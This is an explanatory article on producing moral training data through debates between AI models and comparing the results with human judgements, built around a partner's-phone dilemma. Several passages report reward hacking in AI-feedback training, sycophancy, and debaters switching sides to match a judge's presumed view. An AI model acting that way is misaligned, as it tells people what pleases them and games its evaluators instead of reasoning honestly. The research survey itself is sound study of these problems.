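# Using AI debate to produce moral training data and checking it against human judgement

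## Why moral training data might need reasons as well as verdicts

Moral training data is the text from which an AI language model learns how to respond to questions about right and wrong. Developers have mostly collected it from people, who read about a situation and mark an act as acceptable or wrong, or compare two replies and pick the better one. A more recent idea is to have models write part of the data. Two or more models argue about why a rule of conduct holds and where it stops holding, a judge picks out the better arguments, developers train a model on them, and researchers compare that model's answers with human judgements. The idea draws on research on using debate between AI systems to help people supervise them, and on the collections of everyday moral rules that researchers have built since about 2020. No published study appears to have carried out the whole process.

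### One norm and a hard case

A norm is a rule of conduct that people hold one another to, such as keeping promises. The norm against reading a partner's private messages needs little discussion when someone is merely curious or jealous. It is harder to decide whether a woman who knows her partner's passcode may read the messages when the partner has come home twice with bruises, has stopped seeing friends, will not say why, and turns the phone face down whenever it buzzes.

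A verdict is a judgement that an act is right, wrong or acceptable, given without reasons. A dataset of verdicts would store the ordinary case as a description ("reading your partner's private messages") and a label ("wrong"). A model trained on that pair learns to label this description and similar ones "wrong", but the pair doesn't show which similarities matter. The hard case shares most of its wording with the ordinary one, so the model may well give it the same label. An annotator could add the hard case with the label "acceptable". The model would then have two similar descriptions with opposite labels and no statement of what separates them, which could be the bruises, the silence or even the passcode. Enough further cases would narrow it down, but somebody has to think of them and label them.

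A rationale states the reasons for a verdict or a norm. These help show where the norm applies and when there might be exceptions, which a bare "acceptable" does not. For example, a rationale might say that reading a partner's messages is wrong because people need some part of their lives that they can share or hold back as they choose, and a partner who looks in secret takes that choice away. The same reason applies to a diary or a location history, even if nobody labelled those cases, but not to a shopping list that the couple keep together. It also helps identify exceptions, since a person under threat may already have lost that choice to whoever is making the threat. Even then, it is still a reason to ask first and to read only enough to find out whether the danger is real.

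In a 2018 talk, the philosopher Amanda Askell, who was then working on debate as a training method, made a similar point about the rule against harming someone needlessly. Knocking a person over while shaking hands breaks the rule, but pushing a person to the ground to get them out of the path of a car does not, and the word "needlessly" doesn't help a machine tell the two apart. She also argued that knowing the reasons behind people's preferences reduces the number of questions they need to be asked. Anyone who knows that people eat only so much at a meal never has to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or a thousand hot dogs. This matters because, she said, training on human values might take millions of short interactions with people.

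Judging the hard case well depends largely on noticing which facts are relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) therefore assesses models not only on their final judgement but also on whether they identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, attach reasons to them and recognise what information is missing. The woman does not know where the bruises came from, and a good answer would start by pointing that out.

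### How a model learns from either kind of data

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on example responses, making each response more probable given its prompt. If the example is only a verdict, the model learns how probable one word is after a description. If the example gives reasons before the verdict, the model also learns to produce the reasons, and what it has learned about scope and exceptions may influence the verdict.

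Developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one marked. From these they build a reward, a score that further training pushes the model to increase. When the scores come from a model rather than from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the method is appealing because it works for tasks with no answer key. Moral questions are an obvious example. Its weakness is that the model in training finds and exploits the judging model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. One familiar result is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a view because the user holds it, whether or not it is sound. For example, a sycophantic model would agree with a jealous partner who writes "I have a right to know".

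### What people judge and what is right

Comparing a model's moral judgements with people's shows whether the model agrees with them, not whether it is right. If a survey found that seven in ten adults in some country would let the woman read the messages, we would know what those adults think, but the majority could still be wrong.

This distinction caused trouble for Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 on a large bank of human moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrow range of people behind the data, especially because Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement. Presenting it that way turned a summary of what certain annotators thought into advice about what to do.

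Even the descriptive comparison can be made with either the majority's answer or the full spread of answers. A model that always answers "yes, she may look" matches the majority in the imagined survey but doesn't reflect the three in ten who disagree. Distributional alignment measures how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's. The same book notes that larger models agree well with people's average choices in the Moral Machine study, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare, but that the models' preferences are close to all-or-nothing while people's are graded.

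Reflective equilibrium, as philosophers call it, is a better state than mere agreement. A person reaches it when their particular judgements, general principles and background beliefs fit together after they have considered revising each in light of the others. Someone who believes that reading a partner's messages is always wrong, and also that the woman may read her partner's, has to give up at least one of those beliefs. People usually work out which by arguing, though it is far from obvious that winning a moral debate shows anything about the norm in dispute.

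### Where the idea came from

The debate half of the method comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a game for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. It depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the researchers treat as an empirical bet.

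The theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can check simple statements quickly. If one agent offers an answer x to a question q, the judge can confirm it only when H(q, x) is itself a simple check. If an opponent may reply with any y, a winning answer must satisfy ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and in the ideal case a judge of modest ability can settle every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that H never makes a mistake, but real judges do. In a debate over the partner's phone, the final statement left to judge may be "safety matters more than privacy here", which no quick check can confirm.

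Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments would change people's moral sentiments when those were wrong to begin with. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether the bias changes as the debate lengthens from one step to two or three. They also listed experiments on value judgement with biased human judges as future work.

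Later debate studies dealt mostly with facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical, rate factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two models and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain with human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6%, on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective puzzles and found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved 369 judges an average of 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side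 used them.

All three experiments needed an answer key, and the question about the partner's phone doesn't have one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) covers moral and subjective questions, but it uses only models as judges and leaves biased human judges to future work. Nobody seems to have run the experiment suggested in the 2018 proposal, in which biased people judge a moral question.

The other half of the method began with collections of short moral rules. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) took open-ended questions from Reddit, had three chatbots answer them, and asked annotators in the United States to write a "rule of thumb" for each reply. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action and be general enough to make sense out of context. Three people each wrote one rule per reply, estimated how many people worldwide would agree with it and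 how bad it would be to break it, and wrote a better answer where the chatbot's was poor. The corpus holds 38,000 exchanges and 99,000 distinct rules.

The rules often conflict. One chatbot, asked whether it ever smoked marijuana illegally, replied that it did so to relax. One rule for that reply is that breaking the law is wrong, and another is that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. Ziems and colleagues wanted this variety and said they were not giving authoritative verdicts. They also reported that their annotators leaned liberal and that conservative-leaning workers wrote only 22% of the annotations.

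A rule of thumb gives more information than a verdict but, unlike a rationale, doesn't explain why it holds. For the woman with the phone, annotators might write "you should respect your partner's privacy" and "you should help a partner who is in danger". Both rules are sound, but neither includes the reasons that would show which should take priority.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, starting from an earlier collection of rules. They used models to write contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For instance, setting a fire is worse in a field of dry grass because the fire is likely to burn out of control. The dataset covers 115,000 acts, and people who checked a sample judged 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the reasons valid. But each entry gives reasoning in only one direction, so no reason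 is weighed against an opposing one.

*MoralDial* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned the Moral Integrity Corpus into conversations. In one kind, a simulated user asks a question, the chatbot answers, the user asks why, and the chatbot gives the rule behind its answer. In another, the chatbot's answer breaks the user's rule, the user states the rule, and the chatbot revises its answer. Another question under the same rule then tests whether the chatbot stays consistent with what it said. Training on these conversations raised the chatbot Blenderbot's score on widely accepted norms from -1.1 to 12.5, on a scale from -100 to 100. Leaving out the explanation exercises lowered the score modestly, to 10.1. The scorer was a model that classified only 78.4% of test items correctly, so small differences may not be reliable, but people who chatted freely with both versions also rated the trained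 one's moral views as more widely acceptable (3.55 against 3.05 out of 5).

Sun and colleagues assembled the exchanges in MoralDial from annotations rather than having a model argue with anyone, and in the revision exercise the user's rule always prevails. A chatbot could learn from this to improve a bad answer, or to give way whenever a user states a rule, which is close to sycophancy. The researchers concede that a user with an unsafe moral standpoint might exploit it. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) later described unscripted exchanges in which pairs of commercial models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas, for up to four rounds each.

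Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI. In this method, people write a constitution, a statement of the principles a model is trained to follow, and the model does most of the labelling. The model first criticises and rewrites its own replies according to the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. Then a model compares pairs of replies by the same principles, and its choices supply the reward.

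Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has since spread well beyond this use, and the worry about reward hacking has spread with it. Kenton and colleagues tried debate as a remedy. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second player criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy closed about 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. They list "subjective value judgments" among the tasks that most need such methods, but did not test any.

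### The method in four steps

The method has four steps, in order: argue, select, train and compare. In the first, two models argue about the norm on private messages. Each may be instructed to adopt a persona, meaning a character or value stance, so that one argues for privacy and the other for protection. The protocol sets who speaks when, who sees what, and when the debate ends.

A judge, either a person or a model, then scores the arguments or picks a winner, and the surviving arguments become training material, as examples to imitate or as preference data. Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to morality. In a presentation flip, for example, the verdict changes only because the judge sees the options in a different order.

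In the last step, the trained model answers new cases and researchers compare its answers with people's. Matching verdicts is not enough. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) point out that a person and a model may both call an act wrong while the person sees a breach of trust and the model sees disrespect. This could easily happen when they judge someone for reading a partner's messages, and their verdicts would differ if the partner had given permission in a rude tone. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence in AI models, and that evaluations should show how and why a model responds as it does, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works.

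Published work mostly tests these links separately. The debates over everyday dilemmas test arguing, with no training afterwards. Liu and colleagues test selection using puzzles. MoralDial tests training using scripted discussions, and Machidon and colleagues compare people with models that never went through the earlier steps. Two studies join several links. Kenton and colleagues have models argue, a judge select and the results train the model, all in mathematics. Rao and colleagues have models write moral reasons, filter them with a second model that learned from human ratings, train on what remains and ask people to check the output, but their models never argue. A full test would combine the debates in the first study with the moral reasons and human checks in the second. Even if each step worked separately, the whole process might still fail, because a judge who rewards jargon passes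 it on to the training data.

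## How models are set to argue about a norm

In a debate, at least two models discuss the same question and respond to each other. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of debates between models, excluding cases where a single model criticises its own answer or where feedback runs in only one direction. Two models may defend opposite verdicts to the end, keep talking until they agree, or each argue for a school of moral philosophy. The format affects which reasons for a norm come up and how far people can rely on them.

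### What the debaters start with

The designer of a debate must choose a case, a norm, the positions the debaters may take, and sometimes a persona for each debater.

The models take the facts from a case. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, had ChatGPT write short scenarios in Chinese from a list of words for immoral conduct, and ended up with 472. Each scenario offers two mutually exclusive options, and each option comes with one principle it honours and one it breaks. For the woman with the phone, looking would honour protection and break privacy.

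In designs like this, models debate what somebody should do, and reasons for the norm appear only as a by-product. But if two models were asked directly why it is wrong to read a partner's messages, they would probably agree that it is wrong and have little left to dispute. They could instead both accept the norm and defend rival explanations of it. One debater could argue that the norm protects people's choice about what to share, and the other that it protects the trust between partners. Only the first explanation also applies to looking through a stranger's phone, which takes away the stranger's choice but breaks no trust.

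Personas can include a background (who the agent is and what it knows), a personality (how it argues) and a stance (the position it must defend). Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues examined, 53.6% gave the agents no persona. In 81.5%, every agent used the same underlying model, so any disagreement had to come from the instructions or from chance variation in the output. Different personas do not always produce different reasoning, and one team in the review had to give its agents different reasoning strategies as well.

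When personas have an effect, they influence which values a model appeals to. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. Age, class and country often made no reliable difference. In the phone case, a persona that cares about loyalty might object to the secrecy, while one that cares about harm would start from the bruises. The patterns resemble what psychologists have found in people, which is encouraging if a persona is meant to represent a real point of view, but the researchers warn that a model could produce the same patterns by repeating stereotypes.

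### A short debate about the phone

For example, one debater might have to defend the partner's privacy and another the woman's decision to look. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into parts helps to show what each turn contributes. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses it in its own debate system. An argument makes a claim, offers grounds for it, and relies on a warrant that connects the two. Toulmin's fourth part, the rebuttal, is an exception, or a circumstance in which the warrant fails, whereas in debating a rebuttal is a reply that attacks the other side's argument.

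The privacy debater speaks first, arguing that the woman should leave the phone alone (the claim) because her partner turns it face down whenever it buzzes and clearly doesn't want her to see it (the grounds), and because people are entitled to decide which parts of their lives to share (the warrant). Only the warrant gives a reason for the norm, since the claim is a verdict and the grounds are facts about one couple.

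The protection debater accepts the reason for the norm but argues for an exception, since a partner under threat may no longer be the one choosing to stay silent. This exception follows from that reason, unlike a general appeal to safety.

The privacy debater then replies that nobody knows where the bruises came from, so the exception may not apply. The debater adds that if someone really is controlling the partner, that person may also be checking the phone, and a message that the woman has opened could put the partner in more danger. The debater disputes the facts of the case but not the exception itself.

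In the fourth turn, the protection debater concedes part of its position and proposes a narrower exception. It argues that the woman should first tell her partner what she has noticed and ask about it, and should look only if she gets no answer and sees a new sign of danger. Neither debater had stated these conditions at the start.

It is easier to label these turns than to say how good they are. Jackson, Luck and Black, in *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory*, define a formal game of moral debate and note that the lack of universal criteria for assessing moral reasoning makes this hard. Giovannelli and Kent try to put numbers on it. Their models give each claim a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. That suits the phone case, since doubt about the bruises limits the strength of the exception. For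 the whole position they use, by default,

strength = (average strength of the claims) × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. A position that rests on one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, while a position with three claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.525. The system shows its models which revisions would raise the score, so a model has an incentive to add reasons. But a norm can rest on one good reason, and two weaker ones don't make it any sounder.

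### Assigned sides

In the phone debate, both debaters had to defend the side they were given. The advantage is that one of them always looks for an exception, even when both models would otherwise have agreed on the norm. Motger and colleagues point out that fixed stances may also create a conflict the question doesn't call for. For example, a debate on whether one may poison a neighbour's dog for barking would need one model to defend poisoning it.

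A model may also have to argue for something it would normally reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this. They collected 300 questions with no answer key. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 were contested matters of opinion. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

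The four models debated one another in every pairing. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. The researchers told the debaters that winning was the main objective and forbade them to concede. Under those rules, the protection debater would have had little reason to make the fourth turn in the phone debate, which set out when the woman may look.

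To measure persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first one wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In debates where both sides wrote at once, which avoids giving anyone the last word, o3 came out well ahead at 110.7. Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The researchers then rated each model separately for the debates in which it defended its prior view and those in which it opposed it. All four had higher ratings when they defended their own view.

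Carro and colleagues read this as support for the assumption behind the 2018 debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that many of the questions have an easier side. One asks whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and anyone would struggle to defend the bribe, whatever they believed. The four models also shared some priorities, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. The judging model may well have had similar ones, and on average it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of these debates, whoever was arguing. The researchers didn't measure its views beforehand, so they can't rule out that some of the apparent advantage of sincerity came from arguing for what the judge already thought.

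Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its prior view and one against it, without knowing which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to pick the argument against the model's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though such arguments did worse in debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it does with human liars, though they say it is unclear whether this applies to models. A debater on the harder side may also need examples and evidence because it can't rely on what the judge already accepts.

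Training data from moral debates will tend to favour the models' existing views if a judge picks winners, but may favour the opposite views if the judge scores clarity and evidence. The same debates about the phone could therefore teach a model to lean towards privacy or towards protection.

Letting models choose their own sides does not guarantee sincerity. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues asked a model which side it wanted to defend and described the judge as somebody likely to disagree with the model's prior view. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, which they rarely did without the description.

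### Free positions with revision

Some designs let debaters change their minds. Liu, Song and colleagues took 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they or the other party behaved badly, choosing ones that had split human annotators. They paired personas that disagreed about who was more to blame. The two models took turns for up to five rounds, and after each turn the speaker rated the blame again on a five-point scale. The debate stopped when the ratings matched. Pairs of models in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* also have to settle each dilemma together.

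Unlike a debate with fixed sides, this format can record the argument after which a model changed its rating. If the protection debater lowers its rating right after hearing that opened messages could endanger the partner, that consideration was probably relevant. The format also makes it natural for a debater to narrow its claim, as in the fourth turn of the phone debate.

The weakness of ending a debate when the models agree is that they may settle on the same rating before either has explained what makes the act wrong. Critics of such debates have noted that groups of models converge more strongly than groups of people do. Liu, Song and colleagues also had a model score each turn for its appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. All three scores generally fell as the debate went on, emotion the most and logic the least, which the researchers describe as more tempered argument. But since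 the logic score fell too, the later turns may simply contain less argument, and a developer looking for reasons might do better to keep the early turns.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues combined the two formats to test how firmly a model holds its view. One model chose an option, and a second model had to defend the option the first had rejected. After two rounds, the first model chose again, rated its certainty from 1 to 3 and explained its choice. This explanation has the advantage of being written after the model has heard the opposing case. But a model that changes its choice may be reacting to the pressure rather than the reasons, and its explanation won't necessarily show which.

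### One ethical theory per speaker

Another way to get different reasons is to give each speaker a different moral theory. In the phone case, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would compare the harm of secret reading with the danger to the partner. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules, would ask whether the woman may override somebody's refusal to share. A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and caring person would do in her place. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a classroom system in which agents for care ethics, deontology and pragmatism join a group discussion.

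In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a more formal version for medical ethics, with six personas that all run on OpenAI's o3. Zohny gave each persona a core principle, typical questions, decision criteria, a style of argument and a list of "forbidden moves", or lines of reasoning it should avoid. The personas debated a case in which a group of English hospitals had 32 ventilators for 58 patients. They gave opening statements, answered one another and then voted by secret ballot on four fixed policies.

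Zohny ran the debate with two panels. The second had a deontologist and a legal adviser in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. Both panels chose the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties with a weighted lottery and doesn't take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Their reasons differed, with the second panel focusing more on legal risk, public trust and moral injury (the distress of staff who have to act against their conscience). The four personas that were on both panels also changed their final positions from one debate to the other. Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome. However, each panel debated only once, and o3's answers vary from run to run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

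Knowing that several lines of reasoning support the same verdict is useful for training data, but the method assumes that each speaker really reasons from its theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this assumption on three fairly small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They asked each model to answer as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, and framed each scenario in three different ways. With help from Gemini and human annotators, they translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers from the same theory. The share of comparisons with a contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

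Larger models may be more consistent, and some of the contradictions may be reasonable, because the new framing sometimes changed what was at stake. But a speaker that contradicts its own theory is mainly using the theory's vocabulary, and a model trained on such turns could learn to mention duty without learning which actions a duty forbids.

Giovannelli and Kent avoid part of this problem by assigning the ethical theory to the adjudicator who scores the debaters. The debaters differ instead in what they count as good evidence. They found that the adjudicator's values largely determined the direction of the debate, so their design still depends on which theory the adjudicator is given.

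### One model on both sides

In the simplest arrangement, a developer asks one model to argue for a norm and then against it. Neither text rebuts the other, so Motger and colleagues wouldn't count this as a debate, but it does show how easily a model can justify either side.

In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, to explain in moral terms why each of 2,140 social media comments was sexist and also why it was not. The source dataset labels all of these comments as implicitly sexist, for instance through stereotypes or backhanded compliments. The prompts drew on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, in this version care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

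Human raters then read 600 pairs of explanations. Depending on the model, they found 71% to 92% of the criticisms at least somewhat helpful for understanding why somebody would call the comment sexist, and 78% to 94% of the defences at least somewhat helpful for understanding why somebody would not. The defences scored higher for seven of the eight models. The raters explained that they would have found it hard to think of the defences themselves.

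Several models appealed to different values depending on which side they argued. GPT-3.5, for example, cited care and equality when criticising a comment, and proportionality, loyalty and authority when defending it. Mistral appealed to authority on both sides, citing a woman's authority over her own life in one case and the commenter's authority over his decisions in the other. Some defences were fluent but absurd, such as Llama 2's claim that a comment describing women as accessories recognised their worth as human beings.

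These results have limits. The researchers began with 14 models and kept the eight that wrote relevant and fluent explanations for both sides. Claude 2 refused to defend the comments. The original annotators had disagreed about nearly half of the comments, so some comments were open to argument. The raters judged whether an explanation was helpful, not whether it was convincing.

Even so, the figures suggest how little a rationale proves. By Bayes' rule, hearing a good rationale for a position should change the odds that the position is right as follows:

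odds afterwards = odds before × P(good rationale if right) / P(good rationale if wrong).

If the label "sexist" is right for all of these comments, and a "good" rationale is one that the raters found at least somewhat helpful, then GPT-3.5 gives a good rationale 87% of the time for the right position and 88% of the time for the wrong one. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.99, so a good rationale barely changes the odds that a position is right. The calculation is crude, but the result would be similar for any model that can argue both sides equally well.

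A model can write a fluent rationale for almost any norm, including that partners should have no secrets from each other and that they should never look at each other's phones. So the existence of a rationale is no evidence that the norm holds. A model's refusal to write one isn't evidence against the norm either, since it mostly reflects what the developers trained the model to avoid.

Asking a model to argue both sides and trusting the better case can mislead, because some accusations are easier to write than the replies to them, whether or not they are true. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 score models' explanations of sexist comments, and the criticisms scored higher than the defences. That could be because sexism is harder to justify, but in a control experiment with comments that were not sexist, it was still easier for the models to argue that they were.

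## How arguing changes the models' verdicts

Many debates between models end with a verdict that both sides accept. Two models may start on opposite sides of the phone case and both end up saying that the woman may look, but the better argument may not be the reason they agree. Researchers can check this by keeping the dilemma and the models the same and changing something morally irrelevant, such as who speaks first. If the verdict changes too, it depended on more than the arguments.

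### One set of dilemmas, two protocols

Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen made this comparison in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum that also supplied the disputes in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated each post in pairs. They chose from five verdicts: the post's author is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to say. The models were instructed to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change their verdicts merely to reach agreement.

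Under the parallel protocol, each model gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and answered again, for up to four rounds. The revision rates in the table are the share of all 1,000 dilemmas in which a model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Revision rates | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
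| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

These rates understate how one-sided the revisions were, because they include the dilemmas on which the models agreed at once. Of the 339 dilemmas on which Claude and GPT-4.1 first disagreed, Claude revised its verdict in 282 (83%) and GPT-4.1 in 31 (9%). Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in six of 464 disagreements. The agreed verdicts from GPT-4.1's debates were therefore mostly the ones it started with. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, siding with the author in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini.

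Under the sequential protocol, the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude immediately agreed in only 40%, compared with 66% when neither saw the other's answer. GPT-4.1 therefore yielded more than Claude in this setup, though it hardly ever yielded in parallel debates. When all three models spoke in turn, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the order still affected the verdicts. More than 70% of dilemmas ended in the author's favour when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, and that effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

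### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain these results with two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that it has already seen in the debate. To measure them, they fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α·S + γ_prev·P + γ_within·W.

Here θ is the debater's general tendency to give that verdict and φ is how strongly the dilemma favours it. S is 1 if the debater gave the verdict in the previous round and 0 if not. P counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and W counts how often it has come up so far in the current one. The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. α measures inertia, and the two γ terms measure conformity.

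For GPT-4.1, γ_within is 2.22, so a verdict from another model earlier in the same round multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 will give the same verdict by e^2.22, or about 9.2. Suppose that, leaving aside the other possible verdicts, GPT-4.1 on its own would have a 20% chance of blaming the woman in the phone case and an 80% chance of siding with her. The odds of blame are then 1 to 4. If another model has just blamed her in the same round, the odds rise to 9.2 to 4, a probability of about 70%.

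Another model's verdict from an earlier round had much less effect on GPT-4.1, multiplying its odds of giving the same verdict by only 1.3, while its own previous verdict multiplied them by 8.3. This accounts for the reversal between protocols, because in a parallel debate GPT-4.1 has already given a verdict by the time it reads the other side, and in a sequential one it may not have. A verdict from another model in the same round had almost no effect on Claude, multiplying the odds by 1.03, and it halved DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of giving that verdict. Adding further terms changed the size of these estimates, but the differences between the three main models stayed about the same.

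Some of the protocol's effect comes before the models exchange any arguments. Gemini sided with the author in about 27% of dilemmas when working alone, but in 51% of its first verdicts when given debate instructions. Instructing the models to prioritize convincing their opponent also left more debates unresolved, between 15% and 24% depending on the pair.

The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or constructive dialogue. Overlap was the number of values two explanations shared divided by the number that appeared in either, so two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, score 3/7, or 0.43. In parallel debates that started in disagreement and ended in agreement, overlap rose by 30% to 60%. In those that never reached agreement, it rose by 6% to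 17%. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal boundaries and autonomy. They may have been persuaded, or they may have borrowed from an explanation they had just read because their new verdict needed a new explanation.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this order of events on 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgement. Three copies of the same model debated each question. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Where a model had changed its answer, the researchers cut off its response before it had written any reasoning and made it answer immediately. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its new answer in 65.4% of the cases from debates, compared with 22.3% of those from solitary reconsideration. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B.

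So a model that changes sides often writes its reasons after the change. Overall, the other models' reasoning still had more influence than their bare answers, but the same text had a different influence when the researchers labelled it as the model's own rather than another's. For a developer who wants to know which argument settled the phone case, the opponent's last turn is better evidence than the later explanation from the model that changed sides.

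### Groups that accept more harm

In the Reddit debates, different models pulled one another toward their own starting positions. A group's verdicts can also shift when all its members are copies of one model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models standard dilemmas from moral psychology. Many of these dilemmas ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to help several. A utilitarian answer accepts the harm because total welfare is higher. Each model first rated the act's acceptability on its own, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgement. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

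Groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable. The shift was 0.31 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.4. In personal dilemmas, such as physically pushing someone to their death to save five others, the shift was 0.594, or a factor of 1.8. In impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person, the shift was not significant. Gemma 3 had the largest shift overall, at 1.65. GPT-4.1's shift was 0.57 and was significant only in groups of three.

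Groups of people shift the same way. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study that attributed the whole human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no loss of respect for moral rules. They gave the models questionnaires that separate these influences and found no single cause. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 even became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcome. Five of the six models scored higher in groups on a scale of willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. Keshmirian and colleagues also propose that some models become more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the evidence for this is weak because the pooled result shows such a rise while the estimates for individual models are mostly negative.

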